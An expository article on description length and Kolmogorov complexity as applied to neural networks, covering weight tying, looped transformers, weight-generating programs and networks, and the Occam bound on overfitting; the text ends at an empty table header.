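# Description length and neural network architecture: whether repeated modules make simpler models that generalise better

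## Kolmogorov complexity, description length and generalisation

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in a given code. Since the 1960s, mathematicians and statisticians have used this quantity to make Occam's razor precise. Occam's razor is the rule that one should prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well, and they define the simpler explanation as the one with the shorter description. The rule is especially relevant to neural networks because engineers build many of them by repeating one part, which can shorten their description.

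Consider two networks of 24 blocks, one in which all the blocks have identical weights and another in which each block has its own. The first looks simpler because a full description of it needs only one block's weights and an instruction to use the block 24 times. But "simpler" could refer to the wiring diagram, the weights, or what the network does with an input, and a network can be simple in one of these senses but not another. The usual reason for expecting a short description to help with new data is that there are few short descriptions, so one that fits a lot of data probably doesn't do so by luck. A theorem called the Occam bound uses this argument to put a limit on error.

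### What repeats in a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels. It does this in steps called layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Training starts from random weights and gradually changes them to reduce the loss, a measure of error on the training examples. A block is a group of layers that designers use as a unit when building networks.

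Neural networks can use repetition in several ways. A convolution slides one small filter of weights across the whole image, so weights that detect an edge in one corner detect it everywhere. A transformer, the design behind current language models, is a stack of blocks with the same structure. Each block first mixes information between positions in the text and then processes every position separately. In an ordinary transformer each block has its own weights, so only the structure repeats. A looped transformer applies one block, or a short stack of blocks, several times with the same weights. Using the same weights in several places is called weight tying, and a network without it is untied. The 24 identical blocks in the example are a looped network, because running 24 identical copies in sequence does the same arithmetic as running one block 24 times.

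### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that prints x and then stops. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (Kolmogorov, 1968) presents the idea alongside the older combinatorial and probabilistic measures of information. It is a translation of a Russian paper from 1965.

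A string of 10,000 ones has low complexity. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that a one-line loop prints it, and that apart from the loop's fixed text the program need only contain the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. A string of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. This is because there are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one in 2^k of the strings of length n can shrink by more than k bits. The same argument applies to the labels in a data set. Large networks can memorise random labels perfectly, but Blier and Ollivier (2018) show in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that no code, with or without a network, is likely to shorten such labels by more than a few bits.

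The definition carries over from strings to functions. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f(x) given x, and this version applies to the function a network computes.

All of this seems to depend on the programming language. The invariance theorem limits the dependence. For two suitable languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The proof constructs a U program for x by placing an interpreter for V, written in U, before the shortest V program for x. The constant c is the length of the interpreter. The restriction to "suitable" machines is needed because some machines can run any program but lengthen it by more than any constant. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a machine that accepts a program only as a row of ones whose length encodes the program.

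The theorem sets no upper limit on c. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to exploit this by altering an ordinary language so that one very short program prints a long string of your choice. The theorem still holds for the altered language. Kolmogorov's defence, quoted in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), was to suppose that sensible languages would agree to within "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", which is close enough to speak of the complexity of *War and Peace*.

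A constant of a few hundred bits doesn't affect which of two neural networks is simpler if the shortest descriptions of their weights differ by billions of bits. But when two architectures differ by only one line of source code, the difference is well within the constant, so we can't call either one simpler without specifying the description language.

A second difficulty is that no program can compute K. If one could, it could be used in another program that goes through all strings in order, computes K for each, and prints the first string whose complexity is at least m. This program has a fixed length c, apart from the number m, which takes roughly 2 log₂ m bits to write in a form that marks its own end. For m equal to a million, that is about 40 bits. A program of c + 40 bits would then print a string that has no program shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction if c + 40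 is less than a million. If c is too large for that, a larger m gives the same contradiction.

The length of any program that prints a file is an upper bound on the file's Kolmogorov complexity, K. One such program is a gzip-compressed copy of the file together with the decompressor. A longer search may find a shorter program, but in general there is no way to tell whether that program is the shortest. Every published description length of a network is therefore an upper bound that depends on the chosen code, and a high figure may mean that the network is complicated or only that the code is poor.

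### Every code is a prior

A receiver who reads a stream of bits has to know where one codeword ends and the next begins. Prefix-free codes solve this by containing no codeword that is the beginning of another; 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code. Now toss a fair coin over and over. The chance that the tosses start with a particular codeword of length L is 2^(−L), and because no codeword begins another, at most one of them can come up. The chances therefore add up to at most one:

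Σ 2^(−L) ≤ 1.

This is the Kraft inequality. In the example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so the code has no room for a fifth codeword. Short codewords are limited, and giving one to an object means longer codewords for others.

A prefix-free code defines a prior, a distribution of belief before the data come in, by giving an object with a codeword of length L probability 2^(−L). These values can be treated as probabilities because they are non-negative and sum to at most one. Conversely, any distribution P yields a prefix-free code with lengths −log₂ P(x), rounded up. A model with a ten-bit description has a prior probability of 1/1024, and each further bit halves that. Anyone who chooses a code for neural networks therefore also chooses a prior over them, even if unintentionally.

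Applied to programs, the same conversion gives the universal prior. The formal definition of K admits only prefix-free programs, so a program of length l can receive weight 2^(−l), and an object x the weight 2^(−K(x)). According to a theorem in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, this prior comes within a constant factor of every computable distribution f at once:

2^(K(f) + c) · 2^(−K(x)) > f(x) for all x.

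Coding data with the universal prior takes at most K(f) + c more bits than coding it with knowledge of the true source f. This excess is small when the source is simple, but the theorem does not guarantee that it is. Because K is uncomputable, the prior is an ideal that practical codes can only approach from above.

### Sending data with the help of a model

Practical codes for learning problems are usually explained as a message from one person to another. For example, Alice has sixteen photographs, fourteen labelled "cat" and two labelled "not cat", and Bob has the same photographs without the labels. Alice needs 16 bits to send him the labels uncompressed.

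With a two-part code, Alice first sends a model and then the labels coded with the model's help, and the description length is the sum:

L(model) + L(data given model).

The crudest model ignores the photographs and gives "cat" one fixed probability. Suppose Alice and Bob have agreed on seven possible values, from 1/8 to 7/8, so that Alice can name one in three bits. She picks 7/8. A label with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so each "cat" takes 0.19 bits and each "not cat" takes 3, which makes 8.7 bits for all sixteen labels. Adding the three bits for the probability gives 11.7, less than the raw 16. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model that makes this sum smallest.

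A prequential code replaces the first part with a learning rule that Alice and Bob agree on in advance. Alice encodes each label using the model that the rule produces from the earlier labels. Suppose that after n labels, of which k were "cat", the rule predicts "cat" with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). The first label takes one bit. If it is "cat", a second "cat" takes 0.58 bits and a third takes 0.42. After ten "cat" labels in a row, another takes 0.13 bits and a different label takes 3.6. Fourteen "cat" labels and two others take 11.0 bits in total, whatever their order. Alice never has to send a probability, because Bob can compute it by applying the rule to the labels he has already received.

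With real networks, the learning rule is the whole training procedure, including the random seed, and Bob retrains the network after each batch of labels he decodes. A model that learns from few examples gives a short code. One that learns slowly gives a long code, even if it ends up accurate. Blier and Ollivier tested an image network that predicted better than chance after about 1,000 examples, but its total code length only fell below that of the raw labels after 5,000.

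In the cat example, the final rule gives "cat" a probability of 5/6. If that probability had been fixed in advance, encoding the sixteen labels would have taken 8.9 bits. The prequential message is 2.1 bits longer because the probability was not known at the start. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) takes this surplus as the model's description length and equates it with the area under the curve and above the final loss on a plot of loss against examples seen.

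That reading needs some care, because every bit Alice sent encoded labels and none was set aside for weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove a version of it, in which the surplus is on average at least the description length of the trained weights, provided the network fits its training labels closely without simply storing them. This length is measured under an unusual code, one matched to the distribution of weights that the training procedure would produce on those inputs. It could be quite different under another code.

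### What a weight costs

If Alice had written 7/8 as an ordinary 32-bit number, her message would have been 40.7 bits long, far longer than the raw labels. The problem is much larger for neural networks. Blier and Ollivier used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Its 50,000 training labels take 166,000 bits to send raw. Sending a network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many, and Alice would still have to send the labels.

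A weight is a real number, and writing one exactly would take infinitely many bits, so some rule has to fix the precision. The direct way is to round. If the sender and receiver agree on a set of allowed values and a probability p for each, a rounded weight takes −log₂ p bits, which is 4 bits for sixteen equally likely values. Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, list rounding among the ways to limit the information in a network, along with forcing groups of weights to be identical. Their practical objection to rounding was that the number of bits changes in jumps, while training needs an objective that changes smoothly.

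Their alternative was to make the weights noisy. Training then yields a distribution Q for each weight, with a mean and a spread, in place of a single value. Sender and receiver have also agreed beforehand on a prior P. The exchange goes as follows:

1. The sender uses a supply of random bits to draw a precise value w from Q, to some very fine tolerance t.
2. She sends w coded under P, at a cost of −log t − log P(w). This is large, because t is tiny.
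3. She sends the network's errors on the training examples, from which the receiver works out the correct outputs.
4. The receiver now has all the training data. He runs the same learning algorithm, obtains Q, and from Q and w recovers the random bits used in the first step, of which there were −log t − log Q(w).

Those recovered bits could have carried some other message, so they are subtracted from the weight's description length, which gives the method its name, "bits back". The tolerance t cancels, and the average net length is the average of log(Q(w)/P(w)) under Q, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P. Take a bell-shaped prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight that training has pinned to 0 with a standard deviation of 0.001 takes about 9.2 bits. A weight whose exact value hardly matters takes far fewer: under half a bit if anything within about half a unit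 of 0 would do. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace the scheme back to Wallace in 1990, three years before its use on neural networks.

The choice of code makes a large difference in practice. On the CIFAR-10 labels, Blier and Ollivier reduced the total to 89,000 bits with noisy weights and to 45,300 with a prequential code. They kept the best network for each code, so the two figures come from different networks, and the one kept for the prequential code was also much more accurate. Still, someone who had tried only noisy weights would have concluded that accurate deep networks compress their data poorly.

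### Architecture, weights and function

An architecture is a set of functions, one for every setting of the weights. Its description is the source code that builds it, which is short for most modern networks. In the 24-block example, both programs are short and differ by a few characters. One makes a single block and applies it 24 times, and the other makes 24 blocks in a loop. Most of the codes above use no bits to describe the architecture, because the sender and receiver agree on it in advance.

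The trained weights are one setting from that set, and the length of their description depends on the code. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) stresses that one may adopt any prior over the weights of a given architecture, and that each prior shortens the description of some regularities but not others. Tying the blocks leaves fewer weights to encode. But an untied network whose 24 blocks were nearly equal after training would also have a short description under a code that exploited the resemblance.

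Last comes the function the network computes, with its complexity K(f). A network is itself a program, so for any computable code

K(f) ≤ L(architecture) + L(weights) + c.

The gap in this inequality can be very large. A network with random weights and a last layer set to zero gives the same output for every input, so it computes a trivial function even though its weights are almost incompressible. Many settings of the weights also compute exactly the same function, because reordering the units within a layer changes the list of weights but not the function.

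Shaw and colleagues prove that, for transformers, there are codes on weights that close the gap in a limiting sense. They construct weights that act as an interpreter, store a program z in a few extra input vectors, and choose the prior so that the whole arrangement takes as many bits to encode as z does. As the transformer grows, the shortest achievable code length approaches that of the best possible two-part code, up to a constant. Shaw and colleagues note that the constant becomes negligible only when the data are complex enough, and that the guarantee concerns the minimum of the objective, which training may not find.

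### New data of the same kind, and of another kind

"Works on new data" can mean that a network handles fresh examples from the same source as its training data, or that it extrapolates, which means it succeeds on inputs longer or harder than any in training. Suppose a network learns to add from examples with numbers of up to ten digits. Its generalisation gap is its error on fresh sums from the same source minus its error on the training examples. Fifty-digit sums test whether it extrapolates. A small gap does not imply extrapolation, because the network could add every ten-digit pair correctly by a method that breaks at the eleventh digit.

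The Occam bound limits the generalisation gap, which is also what experiments related to this theory have measured so far. Yang and colleagues trained 540 image networks on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation of 0.92 between the prequential surplus and the gap. The training and test photographs came from the same collection, so the study did not test extrapolation.

The argument from simplicity has to take a different form for extrapolation. Many functions agree on all ten-digit sums but differ on longer ones, so no amount of ten-digit data can distinguish them. The choice between them depends on inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one function over another when both fit the data. A preference for short programs would favour ordinary addition, which needs no special rule for the eleventh digit. But relying on that preference requires assumptions about the world and the learner,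 whereas the Occam bound is a theorem about sampling. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, observe that much of learning theory holds the data distribution fixed, while people now expect trained systems to handle tasks nobody specified during training. They propose a measure of how much structure a model absorbs from its data, but caution that this structure may or may not be relevant to the new task.

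## How many bits repeated blocks save

Suppose the 24 blocks in the earlier example belong to a transformer of width 1,024, meaning the network keeps 1,024 numbers for each position in the text. In the usual design, each block has four attention matrices of 1,024 × 1,024 weights, which mix information between positions, and two feed-forward matrices of 1,024 × 4,096 weights, which process each position separately. This adds up to about 12.6 million weights per block. At 16 bits per weight, one block takes 201 million bits and 24 separate blocks take 4.8 billion.

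If the blocks are identical, Alice can send Bob one block and tell him to use it 24 times. Encoding the number 24 so that Bob can tell where it ends takes about ten bits, so the message is still 201 million bits long, and tying the weights saves 4.6 billion bits. These figures exclude the table that converts words into numbers, which both networks need.

### Templates, depth and positions

An ordinary transformer repeats the design of its blocks but not their weights, which saves very few bits. If it takes 300 bits to specify a block's layers, their sizes and their order, then 24 different designs would take 7,200 bits. Using one design for all 24 blocks saves 6,900 of those bits, enough to store 431 of the network's 302 million weights at 16 bits each.

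Tying weights across depth saves billions of bits, and the tying can be partial. *Relaxed Recursive Transformers* (Bae, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Gemma 2B, an 18-layer Google language model, that stores only nine layers and runs through them twice. Doing the same with the 24-block network would leave 12 blocks to send, totalling 2.4 billion bits.

A convolution uses the same weights at every position. *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) compares convolutions with two less restricted kinds of layer. For a colour photograph 32 pixels square, a single 3 × 3 filter covers nine pixels in three colours, so it has 27 weights and takes 432 bits at 16 bits per weight. If each of the 1,024 positions has its own 3 × 3 filter, the layer has 27,648 weights and takes 442,000 bits. If each position has a weight for every pixel in the photograph, in each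 colour, the layer has 3.1 million weights and takes 50 million bits.

The saving for a whole network depends on where its weights are. In one of Neyshabur's networks, which has eight convolutional layers, sharing the filters reduces the number of weights from 3.42 million to 1.45 million. In another, which has one convolutional layer, it reduces the number from 147 million to 138 million, because nearly all the weights are in a later layer that has no filters.

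Transformers already tie weights across positions, since each block processes every word of a text with the same weights. The 4.8 billion bits therefore describe a network whose weights differ between blocks but not between positions. If each of 1,000 positions also had separate weights, the description would take 4.8 trillion bits.

### The cost of the sharing pattern

Bob also needs to know which weight goes where. For a loop this takes a few bits, but other patterns can take far more. Neyshabur gives a code that covers them all. A network has n places for weights, and Alice fills them from a list of k distinct weights of b bits each. A function g gives, for each place, the number of the weight that goes there. The length of the message is

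kb + |d(g)|,

where |d(g)| is the number of bits it takes to describe g in a prefix-free code. Alice also needs about log₂ n bits to state k.

In the looped network, n is 302 million and k is 12.6 million. The pattern, "go through the list in order and start again at the end", takes a short program and a couple of numbers to describe. A convolution has a similarly short rule, because it applies the same 27 weights at every position.

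If the pattern is arbitrary, any of the 302 million places may hold any of the 12.6 million weights. Picking one entry from a list that long takes 23.6 bits, so doing it for every place takes 7.1 billion bits. Alice would use fewer bits by writing out every place's weight in full, which takes 4.8 billion at 16 bits each. Picking an entry takes as many bits as writing the weight itself when the list has 65,536 weights.

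An arbitrary pattern does save bits if the list is much shorter than that. With 16 distinct values, each place takes four bits and the network takes 1.2 billion bits, the same as if every weight were rounded to one of 16 values. Neyshabur concludes that pushing weights towards common values does not improve generalisation "unless there is a structure in place". As a statement about description length, this is a little too strong, because a short list of values reduces the bits per place even without structure. The total still grows with the number of places, though, whereas it hardly grows if the pattern is regular.

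Unstructured sharing has some experimental support. In *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, Nowlan and Hinton (1992) let training choose the common values. Their prior over weights is a mixture of bell curves, and a weight takes few bits if it lies near the centre of a narrow curve. The curves move and change width as the network trains. A curve that covers a group of weights pulls them towards its centre, which allows it to become narrower and pull harder. With ten equally common curves, specifying which one a weight belongs to takes about 3.3 bits, whatever the pattern of assignments.

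*Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*, a conference paper on soft weight-sharing, describes training a small network on only 100 examples to tell whether a ten-bit pattern had shifted left or right. The network got 97.1% of test cases right with soft weight-sharing, 89.8% with a penalty designed to remove small weights, and 67.3% with plain training. But the task was chosen because its good solutions contain many repeated weights. The method also did well at predicting sunspot numbers, where the Gaussian curves fitted to the weights ended up close to one narrow and one broad curve, both centred on zero. The benefit there probably came from having many small weights, with little sharing of larger values.

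### Near-copies

Blocks that differ only slightly can also have a short joint description. Bae and colleagues write each matrix W as

W = W′ + BA,

where W′ is a matrix that the tied blocks share and BA is one block's private correction. If W has d rows and m columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and m columns. The correction therefore takes r(d + m) numbers, while a new matrix would take dm. The number r is the correction's maximum rank, meaning the number of independent directions in which it can change the output.

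With r = 8, correcting a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix takes 16,384 numbers, compared with about a million for a new matrix. Correcting all six matrices takes 2.4 million bits per block, or 57 million for the 24 blocks, which brings the whole message to 258 million bits. At r = 0 the blocks are identical. Each increase of one in r adds 7.1 million bits, and above r = 654, sending 24 separate blocks would take fewer bits.

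Bae and colleagues use this scheme to convert trained models into looped ones. They subtract the shared matrix from each original matrix and use truncated singular value decomposition to find the closest rank-r approximation to the difference. The same method gives a lossy description of any untied network. The amount lost depends on the network. If the differences between blocks are spread evenly over hundreds of directions, a rank-8 correction will miss most of the difference.

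Layers can also share some parts of a block and keep others private. *Tying the Loop* (Jaggi, 2026) tested this on a 32-layer mixture-of-experts model, in which the feed-forward part consists of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each word. Without sharing, the model had 488 million weights. Using one pair of blocks 14 times in the middle of the network reduced this to 121 million and raised the loss by 0.121. When each layer kept its own attention weights and router and shared only the experts, the model had 148 million weights and the loss rose by 0.058. The extra 27 million weights, or 432 million bits at 16 bits each, roughly halved the increase in loss.

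The table gives the length of each of these messages for the 24-block network.

| What Alice sends | Millions of bits |
|---|---|
| 24 separate blocks | 4,832 |
| 12 blocks, to be used twice | 2,416 |
| One feed-forward part and 24 attention parts | 1,745 |
| One block and 24 rank-8 corrections | 258 |
| One block, to be used 24 times | 201 |

### Untied networks with short descriptions

The first row of the table is only an upper bound because it assumes that every 16-bit value is equally likely, which is false for trained networks. *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (2026) notes that the weights of large language models have heavy-tailed distributions, and uses their entropy as the limit for lossless compression. The entropy is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability of a weight's value. If it were 11 bits per weight, for example, the 24 blocks would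 take 3.3 billion bits.

However, a code that treats each weight separately can't detect copies. Twenty-four identical blocks contain the same mix of values as one block, so the code gives them 24 times the length. Gzip would miss the repetition too, because it searches only the last 32 kilobytes and the copies here are 25 megabytes apart. Anyone who wrote out a looped network as 24 blocks and measured it with either method would wrongly conclude that looping had saved nothing.

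Other codes use what the blocks have in common. *Share Your Attention* (2025) builds the attention matrices of all blocks as weighted sums of matrices from a shared dictionary, with separate coefficients for each block. Sending one of the four attention matrices for each of our 24 blocks separately would take 403 million bits. If eight dictionary matrices were enough to build all 24, they would take 134 million bits, plus about 3,000 for the coefficients.

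A code that compares blocks weight by weight can still miss a repeat. Suppose someone took 24 identical blocks and shuffled the 4,096 internal units of the feed-forward part differently in each. The blocks would still compute the same function, but their feed-forward matrices would look unrelated. To reproduce them exactly, Alice could send one block and 23 orderings. An ordering of 4,096 units takes about 43,000 bits, so the orderings would add about a million bits to the 201 million for the block. If Bob only needs a network that computes the same function, she can leave the orderings out. If any program for that function will do, she may not need to send a network at all, since a few lines of ordinary code could replace, for example, a network that had learned to add.

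Researchers often look for redundancy by comparing what layers do, but this evidence is harder to convert into bits. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) examined thirteen language models and found that highly similar pairs of layers were 3.6 to 15.9 times more often non-adjacent than adjacent. This is less surprising given that a 24-layer network has 11 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones, but a code that compares only neighbouring layers would still miss most of the similar pairs. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a study of 3D vision models, cautions that similar representations alone don't establish that a layer is redundant. It also cites evidence that the redundancy found in a language model depends heavily on the objective used to look for it.

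### Looping and running time

Description length does not measure how long a program runs. Changing "repeat 24 times" to "repeat 24,000 times" adds only about 20 bits to the message, but the program then does a thousand times as much arithmetic.

One pass through a block with 12.6 million weights takes roughly 25 million additions and multiplications per word, so 24 passes take about 600 million in both the looped network and the untied one. Compared with using the block once, running it 24 times adds almost nothing to the description length but multiplies the arithmetic by 24, just as adding 23 new blocks would.

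Levin complexity accounts for running time by adding its logarithm to the length of the program. A thousandfold increase in running time adds only about ten bits, which is negligible next to the 201 million bits of a block.

### Programs that print weights

Weights that aren't copies of each other can still have a short description if a short program can generate them. *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (Schmidhuber, 1997) used Levin complexity to search for such programs. *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* (Piepenbrock and Brugman, 2020) repeated two of its experiments.

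The network has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs their weighted sum. In the first task it has to count the ones, so every weight must be 1. It is trained on only three examples. An input that is 0 in all three gives no information about its weight, and ordinary training would leave that weight at its starting value.

Piepenbrock and Brugman's search tries programs in order of length, in a language of 13 instructions, and gives shorter programs more time to run. It ran 74 programs, and two worked. One consists of the numbers 1, 0, 2, 0. In this language "1, 0" means "output the number stored at address 0", and "2, 0" means "jump to address 0". Address 0 holds the program's own first number, 1, so the program outputs ones until it has filled all the weights.

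The second task is to add up the positions of the ones, so the first weight must be 1, the second 2, and so on. No two weights are equal, so weight tying would be useless. But a program of eight numbers can produce them all by repeatedly adding one to a counter and printing the result. The search found this program among 34,341 programs. In both tasks, the weights gave the right answer on every test input.

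Piepenbrock and Brugman put the probability of guessing the programs at 1 in 74 and 1 in 34,341. These probabilities correspond to code lengths of about 6 and 15 bits, compared with 1,600 bits for 100 weights at 16 bits each. The choice of language mattered even for these tasks. With a different instruction for writing weights, the second task needed a nine-number program and a search through 227,417 candidates. Such searches soon become impractical, and Schmidhuber describes the problems solved in his paper as toy problems.

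Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber, in *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, used a language better suited to weight matrices. They describe a matrix as a sum of a few smooth waves, much as JPEG does with photographs. The number of waves doesn't have to increase with the size of the matrix. They described a network that balances a pole on a moving cart in 7 bits, not counting the program that turns the waves back into weights.

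In another of their tasks, an agent sees a signal at the start of a corridor and has to remember it to turn the right way at the end. The search found a network of seven neurons with a 19-bit description and a network of four neurons with a 21-bit description. Both worked in a corridor of five rooms, but only the larger network, which had the shorter description, also worked in corridors of 50 and 1,000 rooms. This is weak evidence that the shorter description was the reason, because it comes from a single pair of networks whose descriptions differ by two bits.

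### Networks that generate weights

The program that generates the weights can itself be a neural network, trained by the usual methods. *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) uses a small network, the hypernetwork, to produce the weights of each layer in a larger one. The hypernetwork's input is an embedding, a short list of numbers that identifies the layer. Two layers with the same embedding get the same weights, so weight tying is a special case.

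Ha and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A hypernetwork with 4,240 weights produced the 12,544 weights in the second layer of their image network from an embedding of four numbers. The image network classified 99.24% of test digits correctly, compared with 99.28% when they trained the layer directly.

This makes the layer's description about three times shorter, and the saving would be larger with more layers. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) points out that the size of a hypernetwork doesn't depend on the number of layers it generates. Each further layer needs only its own embedding. Twenty-four layers of this size would have 301,056 weights, while the hypernetwork and 24 embeddings would have 4,336 numbers in total, about 69 times fewer. This count doesn't show that 24 layers generated in this way would work well.

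### The genomic bottleneck

The same question arises for brains on a much larger scale. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that the human genome holds about 10⁹ bits, while a list of the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) puts the gap at six orders of magnitude or more. By contrast, the genome of the worm *C. elegans* can hold about 200 million bits, far more than the 90,000 or so needed for a complete table of the connections among its 302 neurons.

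A genome that is too small to list the connections has to contain rules for making them. A rule such as "connect to the four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Although most pairs of neurons in the cortex are unconnected, a list of the connected pairs would still take about 260 terabytes, according to Shuvaev and colleagues. An arbitrary sharing pattern has the same problem, because most of the bits are needed to specify which connections share a weight.

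In their experiments, a small network plays the part of the genome. Each neuron in a larger network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Labelling N neurons takes only about log₂ N binary digits each, so in principle the small network can stay small as the large one grows. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train the large network briefly on its task.
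2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's weights.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the small network's output.

Shuvaev and colleagues then measured how well the large network performed with the generated weights, before any further training. The main results for image recognition were:

| Task | Weights in large network | Compression | Accuracy with generated weights | Accuracy after ordinary training |
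|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

On MNIST, shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the small network had encoded where the weights belonged as well as their distribution. Compression was greater on the video game BeamRider, where a network with 3.3 million weights played almost as well as the original after being compressed roughly 3,500-fold.

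These ratios compare numbers of weights. If 16 bits per weight are enough, the 322-fold compressed MNIST network takes about 32,000 bits, well below the 199,000 bits of its 60,000 raw training labels. The compressed CIFAR-10 network takes about 243,000 bits, more than the 166,000 bits of the raw labels. So even with a 92-fold reduction, Alice would save nothing by sending the CIFAR-10 network instead of the labels, and she would also have to correct its mistakes.

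Shuvaev and colleagues expected compression to keep the features that are useful for other tasks, but the results were mixed. A network that started from the compressed MNIST weights learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one that started from random weights. A network that started from the compressed CIFAR-10 weights learned to read house numbers as quickly as one that started from the full set, which was 92 times larger. In a simulated running task, uncompressed networks often learned odd gaits, such as sliding on the back. Networks compressed about fivefold ran normally and adapted faster to a 50% increase in gravity.

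The experiments don't test repetition across depth, because each layer had its own small network. Shuvaev and colleagues suggest using one small network for all layers as a next step.

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a follow-up on networks with recurrent modules, found that generated weights performed as well as directly trained ones and were far more compressible. Ordinary training had therefore produced weights that took longer to describe than the tasks required. The networks were tested on parity, which is deciding whether the number of ones in the input is odd or even, and on a simpler test of memory. Within each module, the directly trained weights were less compressible for the simpler task than for parity.

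## The proof that short descriptions limit overfitting, and the objections to it

A network overfits when it does much better on its training examples than on new ones. The Occam bound limits the size of that difference, using only the length of the network's description and the number of training examples. The proof is short and few people dispute it, but people disagree about whether it has much to do with simplicity.

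### One model, chosen in advance

Suppose Alice writes down a model h before seeing any data, then tests it on m photographs drawn independently from some source. The fraction it gets wrong in this sample, L_S(h), should be close to the fraction it would get wrong over the whole source, L_D(h), for the same reason that a poll of voters comes close to the result of an election. Hoeffding's inequality makes "close" precise:

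P( |L_D(h) − L_S(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

With 50,000 photographs, the chance that the two fractions differ by more than one percentage point is at most 1 in 11,000. The chance that they differ by more than two percentage points is at most about 1 in 10^17.

The inequality doesn't apply directly to a trained network, because training uses the sample to choose the network. If 1,000 people each try to guess ten coin tosses, each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but there is a 62% chance that at least one of them does. That person's success is no reason to expect more correct guesses. Similarly, when a network is chosen for its low training error, that error isn't a reliable estimate of its error on new data.

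### Sharing out the risk of failure

The remedy is a guarantee that covers every model that training could have produced. It relies on the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one failure among several possible failures is at most the sum of their individual chances.

Alice chooses a total risk δ that she can tolerate, say 5%, and divides it among the models. Equal shares would work for a finite list. The Occam bound instead uses a prefix-free code d, in which model h has a codeword of |d(h)| bits, and gives h the share

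δ_h = δ · 2^(−|d(h)|).

By the Kraft inequality, these shares add up to at most δ, even if the code covers infinitely many models. The rest is arithmetic:

1. For each model, set the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality equal to the model's share and solve for ε. The result is ε = √( ln(2/δ_h) / 2m ).
2. Substitute the share. This gives ln(2/δ_h) = |d(h)| ln 2 + ln(2/δ), which is at most |d(h)| + ln(2/δ) because ln 2 is less than one.
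3. Apply the union bound. The chance that any model at all exceeds its own ε is at most δ.

So, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the code satisfies

L_D(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( (|d(h)| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

This holds for all the models at once, so it holds for whichever one training picks, by any method. Neyshabur gives the theorem in this form and credits it to a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David. *Occam's Razor*, a chapter in an older textbook, reaches a similar conclusion about any algorithm that always finds a succinct model consistent with its sample. The chapter calls the result a formal justification of Occam's principle, "albeit in a restricted setting".

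The margin grows slowly as the bound covers more models, because the probability in Hoeffding's inequality falls so fast as ε grows. With 50,000 examples and δ at 5%, the margin is 0.6 percentage points for a single model fixed in advance, and 1.5 points for a model picked from a list of a million, where naming one takes 20 bits.

The proof uses the code only to divide the risk that the bound fails among the models, and any other division would also work. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) presents a version with an arbitrary prior P(h) over a countable set of models, in which the logarithm of 1/P(h) replaces the description length. The prior need not be used in training or even include the true function. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false.

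### The bound in numbers

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. For the gap to be at most 0.1, the numerator under the square root can be at most 2 × 50,000 × 0.01 = 1,000, which leaves about 996 bits for the description, enough for 62 weights at 16 bits each.

Neyshabur's eight-layer convolutional network has 1.45 million weights, which take 23.2 million bits to describe. At that length, the bound limits the gap to about 15. An error rate can't exceed 1, so this limit is uninformative. Random guessing gets 90% of CIFAR-10 wrong, so a useful limit would have to be below 0.9 even for a network with no training errors. That requires a description of under 81,000 bits, or under about one eighteenth of a bit per weight.

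Sharing weights helps, but not nearly enough:

| Version of the network | Weights | Bits at 16 per weight | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
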